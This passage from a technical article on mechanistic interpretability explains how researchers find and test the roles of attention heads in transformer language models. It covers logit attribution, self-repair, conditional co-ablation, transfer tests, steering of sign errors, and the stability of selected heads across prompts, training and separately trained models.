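Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the heads act through later MLP layers, though they did not trace the route. The heads could also act through normalisation, as head B did in the toy case, but the change in scale would have to be large. If the lead were 5 logits, the scale would have to fall by about a fifth to raise the lead by 1.36 logits.

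They also removed all the Gemma heads that appeared to push towards the wrong sign. This lowered the lead by 0.80 on the new integration problems, while removing a control group of heads changed it by 0.02. For comparison, removing the part of five late MLP layers' outputs that lay along the plus-minus direction lowered the lead by 0.91.

Agarwal and colleagues argue that the heads only relay information about the sign, while the MLP layers write it. To show a clear gap between the two, they compare effects of 0.80 and 1.73, but the larger figure covers only problems where the lead started at 2 logits or more. Over all the problems, the effects are nearly equal, as one would expect if the heads supply much of what the MLP layers write.

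### Projecting onto what later components read

The answer direction is one of many directions that affect the model's output. Each later component first takes inner products between the residual stream and its own weights, so a researcher can project a head's output onto those weights instead of onto *W_U*.

For an MLP neuron, the target is its vector of input weights. Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, used this approach on GPT-2 and Pythia models. They first found neurons whose output weights lined up with the embedding of a particular token, so that activating the neuron helps predict that token. They then scored each head by

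$$A = h \cdot w_{\text{in}}$$

where *h* is the head's output and *w*_in the neuron's input weights. The formula leaves out the normalisation before the MLP layer. Otherwise it has the same basis as direct logit attribution, because a neuron's input is also a sum of shares from earlier components.

One head in GPT-2 Large activated the neuron for "as" in phrases such as "as early as" and "as high as", but not in "such as" or "so long as". Two other heads activated the neuron for "number", one in rankings such as "peaked at number one" and the other in identification numbers such as "passport number". Projecting these heads onto the vocabulary may not reveal these patterns, because a head can produce a word through a neuron without writing it directly.

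Such clear cases were not typical. Neo and colleagues had GPT-4 describe when each head was active, then predict from the description alone whether the head would be active on new prompts. For GPT-2 Large, the average score was 0.575, compared with about 0.5 for guessing.

A neuron's activation function also complicates the projection. Suppose a head adds 2 to the input of a neuron that uses GELU, the activation function in GPT-2. If the other components supply −4, the neuron's output stays close to zero with or without the head. If they supply 1, the head raises the output from 0.84 to 3.00. The head adds the same amount to the input in both cases, so the projection shows only that the head can act through this neuron. The head's effect on the answer also depends on the neuron's other inputs and on what the neuron writes to the residual stream.

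For a later attention head, a researcher can measure the effect on where it reads. If an earlier head writes *o* into the later head's query, the later head's attention score for position *j* changes by

$$\frac{(W_Q\,o)\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}$$

where *k_j* is the key at that position, again leaving aside normalisation. If this lowers the score for "John" by 2 relative to "Mary", the later head's attention to "Mary" grows by a factor of 7.4 relative to its attention to "John". The S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small affect the name-movers in this way.

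### Comparing the weights of two heads

Checking every pair of heads on every prompt takes a lot of computation. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, instead use only the weights to find pairs that are likely to interact.

In GPT-2 small, everything a head writes lies in a 64-dimensional subspace of the 768-dimensional residual stream. The query, key and value matrices of a later head each read from a 64-dimensional subspace too. The Projection Kernel measures how much two such subspaces overlap:

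$$\mathrm{PK} = \left\| U^\top U' \right\|_F^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{64} \cos^2\theta_i$$

The columns of *U* form an orthonormal basis for one subspace, the columns of *U′* form one for the other, and the θ*ᵢ* are the angles between the subspaces' best-matching directions. If the subspaces share ten directions and are otherwise perpendicular, the score is 10. Identical subspaces score 64, and two random ones average 64²/768, or about 5.3.

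The links from S-inhibition head 8.10 to name-mover 9.6 and to two backup name-movers, 10.1 and 10.6, ranked in the top 20 for queries among GPT-2 small's 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers. The weights alone therefore recovered part of the circuit that Wang and colleagues had found by patching. The value links were less informative, since only one of the top 20 joined two heads with known roles.

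An older measure by Elhage and colleagues, the Composition Score, multiplies the two heads' weight matrices and divides the size of the product by the sizes of the two matrices. A few directions with large weights can dominate it, whereas the Projection Kernel counts every direction equally. For query links, the two measures had a rank correlation of 0.885 over all pairs but −0.251 among pairs in the top 3% of either. Selecting pairs that score highly on at least one measure tends to lower the correlation by itself, but the two measures would still give a researcher different lists of pairs to test.

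The Projection Kernel weights all directions equally, so it can count overlap along directions that the earlier head rarely uses. It shows what a later head could read from an earlier one. To find out whether the later head does so on a given prompt, a researcher still has to measure the earlier head's output on that prompt and block the connection between the two heads.

### Contributions that later heads erase

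A later component can also read a head's output and cancel it. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023) documented this in GELU-4L, a four-layer language model in which some heads consistently remove what earlier heads wrote.

Suppose an early head adds 2 to the logit difference, and a later head reads that contribution and writes −2. Direct logit attribution shows one head that strongly supports the answer and another that strongly opposes it. Removing the early head also removes the input that causes the later head to write −2, so the logit difference does not change. Removing the later head leaves the early contribution in place and raises the logit difference by 2.

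In this example, the early head's contribution never reaches the output, though other components may have used it before the later head cancelled it.

### Self-repair

Head 36.33 in Phi-4 has the opposite mismatch from the Gemma heads. Its direct contribution of 2.89 logits was the largest of any head that Agarwal and colleagues measured, and larger than that of any MLP layer in Phi-4, but removing the head had almost no effect. The median lead on the determinant task was 17.8 logits, so the final normalisation scale would have to fall by about 16% to offset the loss on its own. Other components therefore probably changed their outputs.

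This partial recovery is called self-repair. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues found that after they removed one attention layer, later attention layers contributed more. They named this the Hydra effect. Besides the change in normalisation scale, Rushing and Nanda found that some MLP neurons normally cancel part of what a head writes, and cancel less once the head is removed. They call this anti-erasure.

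Self-repair makes removal a poor measure of what a head does in the intact model. It also hides the heads responsible for the recovery, since they may do little until another head is removed.

### Conditional co-ablation

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) looks for backup heads by testing every head twice, once in the intact model and once after removing a chosen set of primary heads. A head that matters much more in the second test is likely to be a backup.

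The main test uses the "Mary and John" task in GPT-2 small. The prompts all follow a single sentence template, and their logit difference averaged 2.57. Removing the three name-mover heads lowered this average by only 0.28, although those heads had directly contributed 2.52.

| Heads | Direct contribution, intact | After removing the name-movers | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three name-movers | +2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
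| Eight known backups | +0.57 | +1.68 | +1.11 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | +0.39 | +1.16 |

The backups roughly tripled their contribution. But the other 133 heads together changed by just as much, so the known backups account for only about half of the recovery among the attention heads. Part of the rest may come from the negative name-movers, which have less to suppress once the name-movers are removed.

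The method scores a candidate head *u* using four runs of the model. Let *z* be the logits of the intact model, *z_u* the logits without *u*, *z_S* the logits without the primary set *S*, and *z_{S,u}* the logits without either. The score is

$$\mathrm{score}(u) = E(z_S - z_{S,u}) - E(z - z_u)$$

The first term measures the effect of removing *u* after the primary heads are gone, and the second measures its effect in the intact model. The size of each effect is

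$$E(v) = \sum_i p_i \,(v_i - \bar v)^2$$

where *vᵢ* is the change in token *i*'s logit, *pᵢ* is the token's probability in the intact model, and *v̄* is the average change weighted by those probabilities. Gong and colleagues average this over prompts. It is zero if every logit changes by the same amount, and it requires no answer to be specified in advance.

Suppose only two tokens are possible, each with a probability of one half. Removing a backup from the intact model changes their logits by +0.1 and −0.1, so *E* is 0.01. After the primary heads are removed, removing the backup changes the logits by +0.6 and −0.6, so *E* is 0.36 and the backup scores the difference, 0.35. A head whose removal changes the logits by +1 and −1 in both conditions scores zero because its effect doesn't grow, even though that effect is larger than the backup's in both conditions.

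Scoring the 141 candidates in GPT-2 small takes 284 runs over the prompts, including the run with the model intact. For a model with 8 billion parameters and 1,024 heads, scoring took six minutes on one GPU.

### Why a dormant backup can look irrelevant

Gong and colleagues prove that common ways of scoring heads in the intact model can fail to tell a backup from a head that does nothing. Their example has a primary path, a backup *b* and an irrelevant head *n*. The logits are

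$$z = z_{\text{base}} + \big[q + (1-q)\,a_b\big]\,w$$

Here *w* is a direction in the logits, and *q* is 1 when the primary path is present and 0 when it is missing. Each head has an activation of 1, or 0 if it is removed, but only the backup's activation, *a_b*, appears in the formula.

With the primary path present, the bracket equals 1 whatever the backup does. Removing either head or slightly changing its activation has no effect. The two heads therefore have the same activation, gradient and removal effect, so any score computed from those three quantities must rank them equally.

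Without the primary path, the bracket equals *a_b*. The backup now supplies all of *w*, so removing it eliminates *w*, while removing *n* still has no effect. Only the second measurement distinguishes the backup from *n*.

The proof covers only scores based on those three quantities, and a researcher could learn other things from the intact model. In GPT-2 small, the known backups attend from the last word to "Mary" almost six times as strongly as other heads do on average. Ranking heads by that attention recovers the backups well without removing anything, but it requires knowing what the primary heads do.

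### How well the method finds backups

Gong and colleagues measured recovery by AUC, here the chance that a known backup ranks above another head.

| Ranking | AUC |
|---|---|
| Removal effect in the intact model | 0.603 |
| Best gradient-based score in the intact model | 0.665 |
| Removal effect after removing the name-movers | 0.758 |
| Conditional co-ablation | 0.941 |
| Change in direct logit attribution | 0.971 |

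Measuring heads only after removing the name-movers isn't enough, because the ranking still includes heads that were already important before the removal. Most of the improvement comes from subtracting each head's measurement before the removal from its measurement afterward.

A control experiment replaced the name-movers with other sets of three heads that caused similar damage, changed the output by a similar amount and were at similar depths. The average AUC fell to about 0.40, slightly worse than chance. The ranking therefore depends on which heads are missing, not just on how much the intervention disturbs the model.

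Subtracting the two effects gave an AUC of 0.941, but the top eight heads included only four of the eight known backups, and the top twenty included about six. Dividing them instead gave an AUC of 0.984 and put all eight backups in the top twenty. Gong and colleagues keep subtraction as the default, partly because division is unstable when a head has almost no effect in the intact model.

A head missing from the official list of backups may still help compensate for removed heads, so the selected heads were also tested directly. The name-movers were removed and other heads were frozen at their outputs from the intact model, which prevents those heads from responding to the removal. Freezing the eight known backups lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57. Freezing the method's top eight lowered it by 0.90, compared with 0.27 for random heads, whose results varied widely.

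The last test on this task measured completeness. Gong and colleagues kept a circuit without backups, removed its name-movers, and compared the resulting loss with the loss in the full model. The gap was 0.47 logits. Adding the top eight heads reduced it to 0.24, while adding random heads gave a gap of 0.50. Adding the heads with the largest effects after removal reduced it the most, to 0.18, but those heads include only one known backup, and freezing them hardly affected the repair. A smaller gap is therefore weak evidence that a list contains the right backups.

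The results beyond this task are weaker. Gong and colleagues compared their scores with the freezing test in twelve further cases, all in GPT-2 small. The rankings agreed more often than not in eleven of them, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. They also studied induction heads in eight other models. The selected heads completed the circuit better than random heads in all eight models, but better than the next-strongest induction heads in only five.

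### Measuring the projection twice

The change in direct logit attribution did slightly better than conditional co-ablation at finding the known backups. It requires only two sets of projections, one from the intact model and one after removing the name-movers. Projections from the intact model alone fail to find dormant backups, which write little towards the answer until the primary heads are removed.

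The comparison is not quite fair, because Wang and colleagues identified the backups from their direct effects after removing the name-movers. Gong and colleagues therefore made a second set of labels without removing anything. They looked for heads that attend to the correct name and copy it, then took the five whose direct contributions were weak. On these labels, the AUC was 0.985 for the change in projection, 0.983 for conditional co-ablation, and 0.444 for removing heads one at a time from the intact model. With only five positive examples, the top two methods are effectively tied.

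Projection takes less compute but requires a known answer direction. Conditional co-ablation measures changes in the whole output, so it can also find a head whose response does not point towards the answer. Another limitation of projection is that the top eight heads by change in projection repeatedly included 10.7, a negative name-mover. Its contribution becomes less negative after the name-movers are removed, which counts as an increase even though the head has not started to supply the answer.

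### Where the recovery comes from

In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) removed the heads that retrieve the correct name in the "Mary and John" task. (This is not the Gupta group that studied TabPFN.) They then divided the recovery into parts to separate true increases from reduced suppression.

Let *D* be the direct contribution that the removed heads made to the logit difference, and *H* the amount by which the logit difference actually falls. If nothing else changed, *H* would equal *D*. The recovery is the difference between them:

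$$D - H = R + B + N$$

*R* is the reduction in suppression by heads such as the negative name-movers. Removing the retrieval heads weakens the signal that triggers these suppression heads, so they subtract less. *B* is the net change in the contributions of all other heads and MLP layers. *N* is the effect of the new normalisation scale, which needs its own term because Gupta and colleagues calculate every contribution using the scale from the intact run.

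Removing ten heads from GPT-2 XL gave a recovery of 0.97 logits:

| Source | Logits |
|---|---|
| Other heads and MLP layers contributing more | 0.51 |
| Reduced suppression | 0.32 |
| Normalisation (the remainder) | 0.14 |

The suppression heads subtracted 0.41 logits in the intact model, so they lost most of their usual effect. Backup heads can account for at most about half of the recovery, and that half also includes changes in MLP layers and in retrieval heads that the researchers left in place. When the researchers removed twenty or more heads, the backup response was at least twice as large as the reduction in suppression.

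Gupta and colleagues also compared six Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. To make the removals comparable, they chose heads in each model whose combined direct contribution was about 0.8 logits towards the correct name. In the smallest model, removing the chosen heads raised the logit difference by 0.07, so they would look slightly harmful in a removal test. In the largest model, removing the chosen heads lowered the logit difference by 0.58.

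Larger models may still have backups, even though their overall response is smaller. In the 12-billion-parameter model, the other attention heads compensated for only 0.07 logits overall, but freezing 34 heads that had responded helpfully increased the loss by about 0.30. Gupta and colleagues suggest that helpful and harmful responses partly cancel, though they did not test this. They studied only one trained copy of each Pythia model, so factors other than size could explain some of the differences.

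### Interpreting the combinations

A researcher can compare a head's projection with its removal effect, then run a further test suited to the result before deciding whether to shortlist the head.

| Projection | Removal effect | Likely explanation | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | The head contributes directly to the answer | Compare it with other heads from the same layers, and check whether the effect is specific to the task |
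| High | Low | Other components repair the loss, or a later component erases the contribution | Project all heads again after the removal, then freeze the ones that changed |
| Low | High | Later components use what the head writes, or its removal changes the normalisation scale | Project it onto later neurons and heads, block those routes, and record the final scale |
| Low | Low | The head is irrelevant to the task, or it is a dormant backup | Remove the main contributors first, then test the head again |

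## What can be claimed about a selected head

After a head passes projection and removal tests, researchers usually name it by its role, such as "name mover" or "retrieval head". These tests do not establish that the head does one identifiable job or that it would do the same job on other prompts, although the name implies both. They also do not establish that changing the head would change the behaviour, which readers may infer from the name.

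### Four kinds of evidence for a role

Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, separates four properties that studies often run together:

- **Necessity:** removing the head damages the behaviour.
- **Decodability:** a simple classifier can read information about the task from the head's output.
- **Same-prompt repair:** after an ablation, restoring the head's original output at some positions of the same prompt undoes the damage.
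- **Cross-prompt transfer:** copying the head's output from a prompt that asks for one computation into a prompt that asks for another makes the model carry out the first one.

Quirke calls this an evidence ladder, although a head that passes one test may fail the next.

The study used the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral-7B. Five families of prompts required computation: arithmetic, comparing numbers, properties of digits (such as odd or even), dates, and clock times. A sixth family, factual questions, served as a control. Each family had 25 prompts.

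To find candidates, Quirke set each head's output to zero at every position and measured how much the log-probability of the correct answer fell. A head's selectivity was the fall in its own family minus the largest fall in any other. Removing the five most selective heads together gave a clean result in 13 of the 18 combinations of model and family. The result was not clean for arithmetic in Mistral, where removing the selected heads lowered the log-probability by 0.951 nats for arithmetic and 0.953 nats for another family.

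A classifier then identified the prompt's family from the outputs of the five heads with an accuracy of 76% to 93%. This result is weaker than it looks, because knowing that a prompt asks for a comparison doesn't reveal which one. The family could be identified from Mistral's comparison heads 91% of the time, but the particular request (such as the largest, smallest or middle number) could be identified from the leading head alone only 4% of the time, which is no better than guessing. Quirke still counts this head as decodable. If the head's output doesn't contain the operation in readable form, its later failure to transfer the operation is unsurprising.

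The repair test mainly shows when a head matters. Restoring the head's output at every position would undo the ablation by construction, so the useful result is how much of the repair comes from the prompt positions and how much from the answer positions. For Qwen's main arithmetic head, 23.12, restoring the answer positions repaired all the damage and restoring the prompt positions repaired 2%, so the head contributes when the model answers. Its effect wasn't specific to arithmetic, however. In a larger check, ablating it lowered the share of exactly correct answers by 9.2 percentage points on arithmetic and by 10.0 on another family.

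### Moving a computation to another prompt

Qwen's time-arithmetic heads looked like good candidates for transfer. Removing all five lowered the log-probability of the correct answer by 1.875 nats, compared with at most 0.486 in any other family. The leading head, 0.0, matters mostly while the model reads the question. Restoring its output at prompt positions repaired 82% of the damage from ablating it, versus 6% at answer positions.

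Suppose one prompt is for the time three hours after 2:00, and another is for the time three hours before 2:00. If head 0.0 carries the instruction to add, copying its output from the first prompt (the source) into the second should make 5:00 more probable than 11:00. When Quirke made substitutions of this kind, the log-probability of the source prompt's answer rose by 1.209 nats, making that answer 3.4 times as probable.

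A control in which both prompts ask for the same operation casts doubt on this apparent transfer. The control can't switch the operation, yet it made the source prompt's answer more probable by 1.338 nats, or a factor of 3.8. Impossible times and wrongly formatted answers also became more probable. Quirke concludes that the copied output carries broad context from the source prompt, with no sign of a specific instruction to add. This is plausible because the head is in the first layer, where it can read only the embeddings of the prompt's tokens, so at most it could pass on a word such as "after".

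Two more controls rule out other explanations. One uses a source prompt with the same answer but a different computation, to test whether the patch only makes a particular answer more familiar. The other copies a prompt's own activations back into it, which should change nothing. Quirke also requires the model's top answer to change, because a small shift in probability shows only that the head has some influence. In a separate test, intervening on part of a Qwen head's output raised the intended answer by 0.222 nats but did not change the top answer in any of ten close cases.

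Quirke tabulates nine representative heads and sets of heads. Eight passed the repair test at prompt positions, but none of the eight transferred a computation cleanly. Copying a Mistral date head's output changed the source answer's log-probability by 0.001 nats. Copying a Llama comparison head's output moved it in the wrong direction, by −0.21. In other cases the answer moved as intended, but the controls moved it about as much. The complete test covered every model and every computation family, but only roughly 8 of their 15 combinations.

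### What a failed transfer means

A transfer may fail because the head does not carry a reusable computation or because the method cannot move one. Quirke ran two positive controls to test whether the method could work at all.

The first used a function vector, an average activation taken from prompts that demonstrate a task with examples. Adding this vector to Qwen prompts that left the task unspecified raised success on comparisons from 26.7% to 80.0%. When the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite comparison, success stayed at zero with the vector added. The head tests resemble this second case because the target prompt already states a different operation.

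The second control used a small transformer with two layers of four heads each, trained to add and subtract single digits and give the last digit of the result. Quirke trained three copies. One developed a compact internal state for the operation, and adding the corresponding direction overrode the prompt's instruction in 94% of cases, compared with 33% for the strongest random direction of the same size. The other two copies developed no such state, so Quirke could not use them to test the method.

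These controls show that the intervention can move a computation in some settings, but neither shows that it would detect a computation carried by attention heads in a full-size model given contrary instructions. Quirke therefore does not claim that the models lack a portable state for choosing an operation. The state could lie in the MLP layers, in a direction in the residual stream, or in several heads together. The prompts also followed fixed templates, and most of the head-transfer results lack confidence intervals.

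Quirke also looked for such a direction in Qwen's residual stream, using sums such as (*a* + *b*) × *c* and (*a* − *b*) × *c*. A classifier could easily distinguish the two operations, but adding the direction produced the other operation's answer in 0 of 32 trials each way, which rules out a true success rate above about 11%. The evidence is weaker for the reverse intervention, because it hardly disturbed the model.

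Some attention heads in a real model carry information that overrides the target prompt, as the S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small did when Wang and colleagues patched them. But those heads carried a fact about the sentence, while Quirke was looking for an operation such as addition. A claim that a head passes on which name occurred twice requires a transfer test for that fact, but it does not require the head to carry a whole computation.

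### Locating a behaviour and changing it

Researchers sometimes validate a location by changing the model there and observing a change in behaviour. But a behaviour that has been located well may not be easy to change. Agarwal and colleagues tested whether it is, using the wrong plus and minus signs that models write in otherwise correct mathematics. Their evidence is mostly about MLP layers and one direction in the residual stream, and much less about attention heads.

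To locate the decision, they applied the logit lens after every layer and found the layer where the written sign's lead over the other sign was largest. They studied five models on two tasks, determinants and integration by parts. In each of the ten combinations of model and task, this lead peaked in the last quarter of the network for 70% to 100% of the errors with a clear final preference.

They then calculated a direction associated with writing a minus sign and subtracted it from the residual stream in selected late layers. On new problems, the share of wrong minus signs this flipped ranged from 4% to 93% (13 of 14 integration errors in Llama-3.3-70B). Subtracting a random direction of the same size flipped 1 sign in 923 across the whole experiment, so general disturbance can't explain the large effects.

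Phi-4's errors were the most consistently late, at 97% on determinants and 100% on integration, but the intervention flipped only about 4% of the signs on each task. About 15 of its late MLP layers contribute to the sign. Replacing the outputs of the 15 layers that had the largest direct contributions with their averages lowered the lead on determinants by only 1.34 logits, out of a median of 17.8. Adjusting the intervention's strength for each problem flipped about half of the signs, so Phi-4 can often be steered, though rarely at the standard strength.

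The measure of location is also rather coarse. Signs that the models wrote correctly usually peaked late too, and so did signs in plain subtraction problems in four of the five models. A measure that gives nearly the same answer for most models and tasks cannot predict large differences in steering. A map showing how many layers contribute and how large the lead is would have indicated that Phi-4 would be difficult.

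Agarwal and colleagues propose that the type of layer predicts whether subtraction works, but their own results don't fit this well. Some layers push towards a minus sign whatever the model is writing, and others amplify the sign it has already chosen. They suggest that subtraction works on the first type but not on the second. When they pooled all the data, however, the intervention flipped 35% of determinant errors and 81% of integration errors in Llama, which has the clearest amplifier. It flipped only 28% and 37% in Qwen, which has the clearest fixed push towards minus.

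Flipping a wrong sign also differs from correcting the cause of the error. On determinants, the same subtraction made Llama's sign wrong in 131 of the 138 cases where it had correctly written a minus, and in none of the 72 where it had correctly written a plus. The direction therefore controls whether Llama writes a minus but carries no information about whether the minus is right.

The claim that a behaviour can be changed through a head needs its own test. Ortu and colleagues ran one by amplifying the attention of two GPT-2 heads, and their result supports the claim for those heads. The heads' large projections alone would not support it.

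### Repeating the selection on new prompts

A claim about particular heads also assumes that another researcher following the same procedure would find the same heads. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, examined this assumption for connections between components in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. The three tasks were the "Mary and John" sentences, subject-verb agreement, and choosing a later year.

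Méloux and colleagues drew 100 new datasets from each original one by sampling prompts with replacement, and used each to search for a circuit. They measured overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of connections that two circuits share divided by the number found in at least one. It averaged 0.561. With paraphrased prompts it averaged 0.799, though the two averages are not strictly comparable because the agreement task was not paraphrased. Changing the method affected the circuits even more. In the instruction-trained Llama, some choices of estimator and averaging rule gave circuits whose overlap with the most typical circuit was below 0.1.

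This is partly because a connection's importance varies between prompts. In exact measurements on GPT-2 small, the standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean. Averaging over 100 independent prompts would reduce the standard error to 5% of the mean, enough to establish that a strong connection matters. But connections with scores within a few percent of each other can still change places at the cutoff. Most studies use fast approximations, which are noisier, with standard deviations often larger than the mean.

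Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its average overlap across resamples exceeds 0.8. This would be a strict standard for a short list of heads. Two lists of ten have a Jaccard index of 9/11, or 0.82, if they share nine heads, but only 8/12, or 0.67, if they share eight. Two lists of five can exceed 0.8 only if they are identical. The share of resamples in which each head is selected would be more informative, because it separates consistently selected heads from those near the cutoff.

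In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) gave Pythia-410M long strings of the letters B and C and measured how the proportion of each letter changed the model's preference between "various" and "successful", neither of which was a correct answer. They searched for heads that removed this change when ablated and reproduced it when patched with average outputs from prompts with the opposite proportion.

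With the letters in random order, three runs selected eight, seven and six heads. The overlaps between pairs of runs (shared heads out of all heads selected by either run) were 6/9, 5/9 and 6/7, and five heads were selected in all three runs. The runs used different random seeds but the same trained model, so they don't show whether a newly trained model would use corresponding heads. With the letters in a fixed order, every run selected the same heads, but all the runs used the same prompts.

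Changing the order of the letters had a larger effect. When the Bs came first, the search selected only head 10.2. When the Cs came first, it selected twelve heads, not including 10.2. Yet patching those twelve heads also reproduced the change on prompts with the Bs first, scoring 0.958 compared with 0.974 for head 10.2, where 1 would be exact. Two lists with no heads in common can therefore pass the same test on the same prompts. Nam and colleagues' gates selected different heads from one run to the next, which supports the same conclusion.

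The choice of answer words also affects which heads are selected. When Li and colleagues repeated the search with "yes" and "no" as the answers, the new list of heads had an average overlap of 0.61 with the original, compared with 0.24 for "cat" and "dog".

Some of the selected heads matter outside the artificial prompts. Li and colleagues gave the model sixteen short reports, such as "the item is open", and asked whether one state had more support than the other. Removing eight heads chosen only on letter strings with yes/no answers lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points, from 77.2%. Removing random heads from the same layers lowered it by 0.8 points, and removing heads chosen on the reports themselves lowered it by 15.2. This is good evidence that the heads affect both tasks. But both tasks have yes/no answers, and as Li and colleagues acknowledge, the heads might help the model produce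 "yes" or "no" without helping it weigh the evidence.

A selection method can have its own source of randomness. Liu and colleagues use dictionaries learned from a model's activations to find CLIP heads that respond to printed text. When they retrained the dictionaries for one CLIP model with new random seeds, the rank correlations between head scores were at least 0.989. In InternVL's image encoder, the overlap between two runs fell from 1.0 in the shallowest selected layer to 0.25 in the deepest, and suppressing the selected heads had no effect. Liu and colleagues take the unstable selection as a sign that InternVL has no localised circuit to find, which is reasonable but rests on a single failed case.

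### Heads that change during training

A head can lose its role during training even when the model already appears to have learned the behaviour. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) follows subject-verb agreement through the training of pythia-1b and ten pythia-410m models trained from different random seeds. The models had to continue phrases such as "The keys to the cabinet" with "are" instead of "is".

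The eleven models learned to make the verb agree with its subject within about 2,000 of 143,000 training steps. In pythia-1b, heads 15.7 and 15.2 carried information about whether the subject was singular or plural to the position where the model predicts the verb. By step 18,000, head 13.7 had become the most important, and it remained so to the end. Accuracy changed little, from 99.0% at step 2,000 to 94.8% at the end. None of the eleven models had the same top three heads at step 2,000 and at the end.

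The evidence for head 13.7 in the finished model is strong. With the model intact, the correct verb form led by 3.48 nats on average. Replacing the head's output with its average reduced this lead to 1.15, so the head accounted for 67% of the preference. Replacing the output with that from a matching sentence, whose subject was plural instead of singular or vice versa, changed the lead to −1.25, which is 68% of the way to a complete reversal at −3.48. A single direction in the head's value output accounted for essentially all of this effect.

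Yao and colleagues also built a circuit from head 13.7 and 18 MLP neurons. On sentences from Wikipedia, averaging the circuit's outputs removed 73% of the preference, and swapping in outputs from the other number produced 82% of a full reversal. The circuit had similar effects on sentences with relative clauses, but failed when an adverb followed the phrase. Yao and colleagues don't present it as the whole mechanism, since head 15.2 still carries some of the signal.

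The neurons were more stable than the heads. At step 18,000, it took 21 neurons at the subject to reach half the full effect, and 18 of them were still in the corresponding set at the end of training. Many neurons that had sent their information through head 15.7 gradually switched to 13.7. So "a late head carries the subject's number to the verb" is true of pythia-1b for most of its training, but a claim that names the specific head is true for only part of it.

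### Heads in separately trained models

Two models with the same design and training data can also develop different heads. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained 26 kinds of small GPT-style model from different random starting points. They made 50 copies of most kinds and five copies of each kind the size of GPT-2 small. Head numbers are arbitrary across separately trained models, so they matched each head in one copy to the head in the same layer of another copy with the most similar attention patterns, measured by cosine similarity averaged over 100 prompts.

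In a model with eight layers of eight heads, the average similarity was 1.0 in the first layer but about 0.70 in one of the middle layers. The middle layers were generally less stable than the first and last, and they were less stable in deeper models. Longer prompts reduced the similarity further. Training with AdamW, an optimiser that limits weight growth separately from its other updates, made the heads considerably more stable.

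A score of 0.70 is the similarity of the best match among eight candidates, not the share of heads that return, and some similarity would arise by chance. The comparison also covers only where heads attend, so two matched heads could have different outputs. The residual stream was more consistent between copies than the heads were, which suggests that different heads can produce similar internal states.

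Bali and colleagues also found that in deeper layers, the unstable heads had more influence than other heads in the same layer. The heads most likely to be selected may therefore be the hardest to find again in another model, which would make a short list difficult to reuse.

### Wording a claim

A careful claim includes the model and its training checkpoint, the kind of prompt, and the intervention. It should also include whether the evidence is for one head or a set, because a set can be necessary even if no single head in it is. The examples below come from results on GPT-2 small, Qwen, Llama and Pythia.

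| Evidence | A claim it supports | A claim that goes too far |
|---|---|---|
| Projection onto the answer | "On these prompts, head 9.9 of GPT-2 small writes towards the correct name." | "GPT-2 small needs head 9.9 to find the name." |
| Removal, with other tasks as controls | "Removing these five heads hurts Qwen's answers to time questions more than its answers to the other families." | "These five heads do time arithmetic." |
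| A classifier trained on the head's output | "The type of digit question is readable from head 28.19 of Llama with 92% accuracy." | "Llama uses head 28.19 to decide what the question asks." |
| Repair in the same prompt | "Head 0.0 contributes mostly while Qwen reads a time question." | "Head 0.0 stores the operation." |
| Transfer between prompts, with varied sources | "The S-inhibition heads pass on information about the repeated name that can reverse GPT-2 small's answer." | "These heads would do the same in any sentence." |
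| Steering | "Subtracting this direction flipped 13 of 14 wrong minus signs in Llama's integration problems." | "Subtracting this direction corrects Llama's mathematics." |
| Repeated selection in one model | "Three searches of Pythia-410M all selected these five heads." | "No other heads could produce the effect." |
| Comparison of training checkpoints | "Head 13.7 is the main carrier of the subject's number in the finished pythia-1b." | "Head 13.7 is the agreement head in Pythia models." |
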